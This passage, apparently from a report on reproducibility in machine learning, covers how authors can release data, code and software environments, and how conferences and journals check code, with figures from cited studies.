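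The REFORMS guidelines by Kapoor and colleagues call for the exact sequence of transformations, preferably as a flow chart, with the steps that depend on the data marked. For example, filling gaps with an average depends on other values in the data, while taking a logarithm uses only the value being transformed. The marks show readers where to look for leakage.

### Data that authors may not redistribute

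A licence or a privacy rule that covers the data seldom covers everything around it. The authors can usually still publish one or more of the following:

| What the authors publish | What a replicator can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifiers with checksums | Whether the replicator's copies are the authors' files | Items that have disappeared, and all preprocessing |
| A script that rebuilds the data from the source | Every step from source to model input | The effect of items that the source no longer has |
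| Controlled access | Everything, including the published score | Nothing in principle, but only approved people can look |
| A small synthetic sample | Whether the code installs, reads the files and finishes | The published score, and any fault in the real data |

Identifiers with checksums work well for datasets of web links. For video datasets, including each clip's length and a perceptual hash also helps a replicator check clips that the site has re-encoded, since re-encoding changes the checksum.

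Releasing scripts is the most neglected option. Few of the hospital studies that Johnson and colleagues examined had public code, even though code that selects patients need not contain their records. Anyone with access to the hospital database could have run such code to recreate the original group of patients.

Under controlled access, a replicator applies, signs an agreement and then works with the real data. This allows the most thorough check, but someone must still be answering applications years later, so an institutional contact is better than a doctoral student's email address.

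Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic dataset with the same columns and formats as the real one but made-up values, and they mention software that generates such datasets. For the invented paper, a few clips the authors filmed themselves would serve the same purpose. The authors should also publish the output their code gives on this sample data, because otherwise a replicator learns only that the program finishes.

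These options work best together. With the rebuilding script and a synthetic sample, anyone can read and run the pipeline, and the few people with access to the real data can check the score.

### Addresses that last

Personal web pages disappear when a researcher changes jobs, and ordinary links stop working over time. An archive such as Zenodo or Harvard Dataverse is safer because it stores the files and gives each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the deposit's current address. Kapoor and colleagues recommend uploading the exact version of the materials that produced the published results to such an archive.

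GitHub is useful for developing code, but it is a poor place to preserve it because authors can change or delete a repository at any time. Tagging the version behind the paper keeps it identifiable after later changes but doesn't protect it from deletion. A sensible arrangement is to keep the working copy on GitHub, deposit the tagged version in an archive, and print the archived version's DOI in the paper. Corrections can then go into a new version with its own identifier, while the old one stays available for anyone who needs the code the authors originally ran.

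Files can be archived without anyone checking that they work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25% of R files from Harvard Dataverse ran on the first attempt.

### Software versions and containers

The Python command `pip freeze` lists every installed package with its version, and the package manager Conda has an equivalent. Each takes one line to run, as Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out. The versions matter because the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, do not guarantee the same results across releases or types of machine.

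Such a list can leave out software installed outside the package manager. The invented paper depends on a video decoder, and if the authors installed it separately, `pip freeze` would not list it. They would have to add its version by hand, along with the operating system, the graphics card and its driver.

A container packages the program, its libraries and most of the operating system, so a replicator can start it without installing anything else. Authors should archive the finished container as well as the recipe for building it, because a recipe that fetches "the latest version" of a library may build something different next year. Even a finished container depends on the host machine's graphics card and driver. On one paper, a *ReproBridge* agent could not install a set of vision libraries that worked with its newer cards. The reworked release fixed this with compatible versions and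 instructions for building them from source, and another agent then completed all six experiments. A container alone might have failed there, so a plain list of versions is worth including too.

*The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tried to run the artifacts that accompany papers at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. Of the artifacts that fully described the required operating system, platform settings and hardware, 78.8% ran, compared with 15% of those that lacked datasets, scripts or configuration files and 7.1% of those without documentation. Careful authors probably do several of these things well, so the differences overstate the effect of any one improvement.

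### Testing the release on a clean machine

The authors' own computers are the worst place to test a release, because everything that the code needs is already there. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) sets a better standard for code written by AI, which is whether the project runs in a clean environment with only the stated dependencies and instructions. Authors can hold their own code to it:

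1. Rent or borrow a machine that has never held the project, and stay logged out of the team's accounts.
2. Download the code, data and weights from the addresses printed in the paper.
3. Follow the README literally, and add every step that turns out to be missing.
4. Run the preprocessing script and compare its counts with the published table.
5. Run the evaluation and the cheapest training experiment, and compare the scores with the paper's.

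If possible, a colleague who did not write the code should test the release on a clean machine. Once everything works, the release should include the list of packages on that machine, since it contains only what the project needed.

Most of the faults this test catches are easy to fix. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists several from published replication packages. Some scripts looked for files in a researcher's own folders, with paths beginning "C:/Users/" or "D:/Dropbox/". Other packages lacked an input file, or failed because the output folder did not exist. The researchers could have fixed most of these faults with a few lines of code or one more upload, but an outsider cannot supply a missing input file.

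Authors are most likely to skip the fifth step. The TinyImageNet code would have passed the first three steps because it ran to the end. Only the comparison with the published loss exposed the wrong labels.

Authors can hand part of this work to an AI agent. The reworked *ReproBridge* releases cost about $140 per paper in model fees, not counting computing time, and the project recommends that authors use the system before submitting a paper. The system's output still needs checking. In the first round of tests, 813 failures became successes but 136 successes became failures, counting each result once for each of the four models. Some of the new failures were caused by choices in the reworked release.

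### What Croissant records

Croissant is a standard format for describing datasets, maintained by the consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file is a text file that software can read, and authors can add one without changing the data. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, divide the description into four layers:

- general information, such as the name, licence and version
- the files
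- the structure inside them, for example which column holds the date
- the meaning for machine learning, such as labels and splits

By February 2026, according to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets had such a description. Hugging Face and Kaggle, another large dataset host, generate them automatically.

Much of the invented manifest would fit the format in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which has fields for each file's size and SHA-256 checksum and can describe splits and the number of records. Checksums are optional, but the specification strongly recommends them for versioned datasets. Authors should compute them carefully, since some of the specification's own examples have 32 or 40 characters, while a SHA-256 checksum has 64. The listed file properties do not include whether a file opens, but authors can record that in a table and use Croissant to describe the table.

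The automatic descriptions are less detailed. For *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) uploaded seven datasets to both hosts and found that Hugging Face's descriptions had placeholder links instead of individual files, while Kaggle's had a checksum only for the whole archive. Their tool calculates a checksum for every file. It runs on the author's computer, so it can describe data that must not leave a hospital, and it processed a 9.92-gigabyte version of the MIMIC hospital database in 13.3 seconds. When the team deliberately removed or renamed a file, a check against the description caught the change. The tool's built-in readers cover tables, images and medical formats but not video, so the authors in the invented example would have to add the clip lengths themselves.

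Croissant is much weaker on preprocessing. It supports a few simple operations for loading data, such as unpacking an archive or extracting part of a file name. For everything else, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, provides text fields where authors can describe how they cleaned the data or filled in missing values. Authors can also name the process that produced a file, but an example in the main specification gives only the label "Corruption Transformation". The sentence "We sampled 16 frames from each clip and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels" would be a valid entry, but a replicator would still face 64 possible pipelines. The simplest remedy is to put the DOI of the preprocessing script in the text field.

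In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked what dataset papers report for each Croissant metadata field. Of 102 papers that people reviewed, 94% described some preprocessing, but only 13% discussed missing data and 4% explained how they filled gaps. Some of these datasets may have had no gaps to discuss. The reviewers judged whether an AI's summary of each field matched the paper, and their agreement on preprocessing was among the lowest, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either the descriptions were vague or the field is hard to judge, and both would be a problem for anyone trying to rebuild the data from them.

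### How common good practice is

Of the ICML 2024 repositories that Wolter and Veeramacheneni checked, 95% had a README but only 39.2% had a standard dependency file. The shares with a licence or a packaging file have hardly changed in years. NeurIPS explicitly asks authors for dependency files, but its 2024 repositories were no more likely to have them than those from ICML or ICLR. Few repositories from any of the three conferences had automated tests.

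The software looked only in the top folder of each repository, so these figures omit files stored elsewhere. They also include dependency files that name packages without their versions, which help a replicator much less.

Developers of AI research agents, systems that carry out parts of the research process themselves, release code much more often than records of the runs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 20 (83%) had released code, but only nine (38%) had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and includes five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry. A missing trace matters more here than a missing log does for the invented video model, because a language model can take different steps each time it runs. With the code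 alone, a replicator can start a new run but cannot examine the one that produced the published result.

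## Rules and checks at conferences and journals

Conference organisers can ask for missing files before they accept a paper, while authors still have a strong reason to provide them. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR encourage authors to submit code but do not require it for ordinary papers, and reviewers do not have to open it.

| Venue | Code | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Encouraged | Reviewers, if they choose to |
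| ICML | Encouraged, and a factor in the decision | Reviewers, if they choose to |
| ICLR | Encouraged | Reviewers, if they choose to |
| NeurIPS, dataset and evaluation papers | Required if software is the main contribution | Reviewers, who must confirm that it is accessible |
| ASIACCS, a computer-security conference | Required, unless the authors have a valid reason | Nobody in 2026 |

### Rules for ordinary papers

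Every NeurIPS paper must include a 16-question checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. The fifth question is whether the paper gives open access to the data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. In its 2026 template, NeurIPS accepts "no" and adds that "papers cannot be rejected simply for not including code", unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors must still offer some way to reproduce the work, but a clear description can be enough.

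Under the guidance for that question, authors should also explain how to get both the raw and the preprocessed data, and give the exact command that produces the results. The invented video paper came with neither the prepared clips nor the script, but it could have answered "no", given a reason and stayed within the rules.

In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code and data with the paper, in a single file of up to 100 megabytes. The invented paper's 25 gigabytes of prepared clips would not fit, but its preprocessing script would take up only a few kilobytes. Reviewers must keep the files confidential and do not have to read them.

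Few reviewers seem to look at the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report on 74 submissions they handled at recent computer-vision conferences as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers. Sixteen of the submissions came with code, and only two of their 48 reviews mentioned it, both just to praise the effort. This is a small sample from one field, but it fits with rules that make reading the code optional.

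ICML tells authors that reproducibility and easy availability of code will count in the decision, although reviewers decide for themselves whether to look at the supplement. ICLR invites authors to add an optional reproducibility statement, which does not count towards the page limit. The statement can point to a complete description of the data processing steps, which the invented paper lacks.

VLDB, a leading database conference, requires authors to submit code, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. Such a requirement does not guarantee that the code is checked. ASIACCS also requires code but had no process for evaluating it in 2026.

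### Rules for dataset papers

NeurIPS is much stricter with papers in its Evaluations and Datasets track. According to the NeurIPS call for papers, reviewers must be able to access a new dataset at submission without asking the authors for it. If the dataset is larger than 4 gigabytes, the authors must also provide a small sample. They must make the full dataset public by the deadline for the final version of the paper.

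In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS recommends Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML but allows other sites. Authors must also submit a Croissant file, and the organisers may reject a paper without review if the file is invalid or the data are inaccessible. Authors can test the file beforehand with an online validator, which also tries to load the data.

Since 2026 the Croissant file must include "responsible AI" fields covering matters such as known biases, sensitive information and intended uses. According to Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, this information should reduce the risk of misuse and misleading conclusions. For a replicator, the most useful required field is provenance, where authors describe how they cleaned and filtered the data, though a single vague sentence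 is enough to fill it.

According to the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, each reviewer receives an automated report on whether a submitted dataset's address works and whether the required fields are present. Reviewers then judge whether the answers are adequate. Authors who submit no code must explain why in writing, and reviewers can recommend rejection if they cannot assess the claims without the code.

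NeurIPS (2026) says in its answers to authors' questions about this track that a benchmark built on existing public datasets need not host them again, but that its authors should provide their preprocessing code. This rule does not apply to the invented researchers because they submitted their work as a new model. If they had submitted it as a new benchmark, they would have been expected to release the script.

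### Whether checklists changed what authors report

NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI (another general AI conference) followed in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has had its optional statement since 2022. Coakley and colleagues used the data from their count of released code to test whether these changes made a difference. For each of seven items, they fitted one straight line to the share of papers reporting it before the change and another to the share afterwards. A steeper second line would suggest that the checklist had sped up improvements in reporting.

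The table gives the slopes in percentage points per year, for all five conferences together and for NeurIPS alone:

| Item reported | All, 2014–2018 | All, 2019–2024 | NeurIPS, 2014–2018 | NeurIPS, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Open datasets | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dataset splits | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Hardware | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Software versions | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
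| Experiment setup | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Pseudocode | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Code release rose by 4.2 points a year before 2019 and by 5.8 points a year afterwards. The checklist probably did not cause the acceleration, because NeurIPS was the only one of the five venues with a checklist in 2019, and code release there did not speed up.

The second line was steeper in 15 of the 35 pairs of lines, which cover seven items at five conferences. If checklists had no effect and each pair were a coin toss, 15 or more pairs would have a steeper second line 84% of the time. Coakley and colleagues therefore found no evidence that checklists sped up reporting in general. The exception was hardware, where reporting sped up at all five conferences, most of all at NeurIPS. Hardware is also easy to report, because naming the graphics card takes one sentence.

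The test cannot show that checklists are useless either. Trend lines compare a conference with its own past, but measuring a checklist's effect would require comparing the conference with itself in the same years without one. Other things also changed at the same time. In 2019 NeurIPS began encouraging authors to submit code for accepted papers, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a report that associates this policy with a substantial rise in papers with code. Authors may also choose a conference partly for its rules, which Coakley and colleagues could not control for.

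The method has its own weaknesses. If a checklist raised reporting by ten points in its first year and growth then returned to its earlier rate, the second line would be higher but no steeper, so the test would not detect the improvement. Growth must also slow as a share nears 100%, and 91% of papers already used open datasets by 2024. For ICML, the second line uses only two years of data. The count also treats a tiny change in slope the same as the jump in hardware reporting.

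Trends also differed between conferences. Reporting of dataset splits slowed overall but sped up at NeurIPS, where authors must answer a question that mentions splits. Reporting sped up for five of the seven items at NeurIPS, compared with 10 of 28 cases at the other four conferences (seven items at each). This is weak evidence that the NeurIPS checklist helped. A randomised trial would be far more informative. The organisers, who already run randomised experiments on reviewing, could give the checklist to a random half of authors and compare the papers.

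### Checking logs and scores during review

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will soon require code, so they propose checks on materials that authors can share more easily. For the first check, authors would submit logs of the runs behind their main claims, including the training settings, dataset size, loss over time and final scores. A reviewer would compare these with the paper.

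Logs can show that a model was trained on undisclosed data. In the invented example, the authors report training on 9,412 clips in batches of 16, which takes 589 steps per pass through the data. A log showing 651 steps would be consistent with also training on the 1,000 test clips. Logs can also show that the authors picked the best of several saved versions of a model.

The second check covers how the score is calculated. Authors would submit the model's answers, the correct answers and the evaluation script, preferably in an online notebook that needs no installation. A reviewer would run the script, compare the result with the paper, and check that the authors had not dropped difficult test items. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two example scripts. The short one took about 5 minutes on average and the long one between 45 minutes and an hour. The trial measured only time, not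 how many errors reviewers would catch, and real submissions may be messier than the prepared examples.

Each paper would get a public rating for both checks: consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. Authors could skip the checks if they gave a good reason, such as private data. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest author could forge both the logs and the answers. They expect the main benefit to be fewer careless mistakes, including some that authors would notice while preparing the files.

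They also want someone to check every code link before the conference opens. Software could do most of this, as it did in their own count of released code. The check would catch an empty repository with a "code coming soon" notice, but not one that is missing one script, because it wouldn't cover whether the code was complete. An AI audit like the one in *ReproRepo* could go further by comparing the files with the paper.

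The most thorough option they discuss is a secure server that would run the authors' code on their data and produce a report, but they consider it too expensive and complicated for the near future.

### Verification after publication

Replicating a paper can take months, but reviewers have only weeks, so some proposals move the checking to after publication. Journals and conferences already award badges, which are labels on a paper's web page. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer-science conferences, has one badge for results that others obtained with the authors' artifacts and another for results obtained without them. Authors usually apply for a badge, and a committee checks the work before publication. The journal *IEEE Access* has a badge, awarded after publication, for code that runs and produces the output its authors describe. López-Moreno and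 colleagues compared the journal with 11 other machine-learning and AI journals and found no verification after publication at any of them.

The group's own proposal would let any independent researcher choose a published paper, test its claims and send the journal a report with a permanent link to the code. Reviewers would assess the evidence, and the journal would add a badge to the original paper. A paper could earn at most one badge for a successful rerun and one for a successful reimplementation, a limit meant to steer volunteers towards papers that nobody has tested yet. If a report contradicted the paper, the authors could respond, and the journal would link the confirmed report to the paper. The group suggests a six-month pilot on 5 to 10 papers.

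López-Moreno and colleagues recommend that journals accept only full verifications, or reports with evidence that a result does not hold. The weakness of this recommendation is that an inconclusive replication, like that of the invented paper, would lead to neither a badge nor a warning, and the next replicator would have to start from scratch.

Such a report has a better chance in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched in 2018 as a community experiment in replicating conference papers. Participation used to be modest. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the challenge received 173 submissions in 2019, while NeurIPS accepted 1,427 papers. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes as the first dedicated venue for such work at a major machine-learning conference. The accepted papers are on the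 programme in Sydney from 6 to 13 December, alongside those from the other tracks.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with open reviews, must accept a paper before it can enter the track. The challenge's committee then does a light check that the paper suits the track. The organisers welcome successful, partial and failed replications, provided that the report is careful about what the team tried and found. Even for this track, the NeurIPS call for papers "strongly" recommends sharing code but does not require it.

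The track gives replicators a publication, which is an incentive in a field that rewards novelty. But readers of the original paper may never learn that the replication exists. López-Moreno and colleagues give this as a reason to use badges, and a journal could easily link both kinds of report.

### Which checks would find the missing files

Most of these checks would have missed both faults in the invented paper, the unreleased preprocessing script and the 50 broken test clips:

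| Check | Missing script | Broken clips |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Only if the authors admit it | No |
| Croissant validator (dataset papers only) | No | Only if it tries to load those clips |
| Log review | No | Only if the log shows that 950 clips were scored |
| Review of the score | No | Only if answers for 50 clips are missing |
| Check that the code link works | No | No |
| AI audit of the repository | Probably | No |
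| Server that reruns everything from the raw data | Yes | Yes, if it stops at unreadable files |
| Independent replication after publication | Yes | Yes, if the replicator decodes every clip |

Logs and scores come from the end of the experiment, so they look the same whether or not the authors released the script. Broken clips show up in them only if the data loader skips those clips, not if it substitutes other clips or blank frames.

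The validator also cannot load records from file types that Croissant cannot handle, because NeurIPS lets authors describe those files without describing the records inside them.

Conferences could prevent many replication problems with little extra work by requiring the preprocessing script and a table of example counts after each step, and adding both to the checks that reviewers already make. A program could confirm that both files exist, but someone would have to run the script to confirm that it works.

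### Objections to stricter rules

Some researchers don't think conferences should ask for code. In a 2018 article that Hicsonmez and colleagues summarise, Chris Drummond argues that reproducibility is not essential to science and that misconduct does little harm. Drummond considers it unnecessary to demand code and argues that doing so would mean judging papers only on narrow technical criteria. Drummond also wrote an earlier paper titled *Replicability is not reproducibility: nor is it good science*.

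This is partly right, since a rerun is weaker evidence than a reimplementation. But people can also find errors by reading code, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with the leakage in the civil-war papers. And most faults replicators find are oversights, such as uploading an old version of the code, rather than misconduct. The worry about narrow criteria applies more to a rule that rejects every paper without code than to a rating that reviewers weigh along with everything else.

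Workload is a more practical objection, because reviewers are volunteers and checking a whole codebase can take days. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that their checks cover only logs and evaluation scripts. They expect most checks to take less than an hour and say one reviewer per paper is enough. At NeurIPS, each reviewer handles four to six papers and each paper has four or five reviewers, so each reviewer would do one check, or occasionally two. Reviewers would also need some time for safety precautions, because the NeurIPS guidelines advise them to run submitted code only in an isolated environment. Badges avoid the problem by leaving the computing to volunteers, but journals would still have to find reviewers for the reports.

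Companies and hospitals may object that their material is confidential. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that logs and evaluation scripts seldom reveal anything valuable, and that reviewers must already treat submissions as confidential. This reply works better for companies than for hospitals. To check the score of a model that predicts deaths, a reviewer needs to know which patients died, and a hospital may not allow an anonymous reviewer to see that.

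For sensitive datasets, NeurIPS permits controlled access if the application process is fast, open to a large section of the public and likely to remain available for years. It gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical data archive whose users must first learn how to handle data about people. Authors who use controlled access for other reasons risk rejection. Confidential data cannot explain most of the missing code. In Coakley and colleagues' count for 2024, papers that used open data but shared no code outnumbered those with private data by three to one.

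A last objection is that rules are unnecessary because researchers already benefit from sharing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code at five conferences from 2021 to 2025 had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. They stress that this is a correlation. Code may attract citations by making a method easier to build on, but well-funded teams and popular topics may also produce both more code and more citations, and authors may take more care over papers they expect to succeed. Even if the code accounts for the whole difference, about half of the papers still had no public code.
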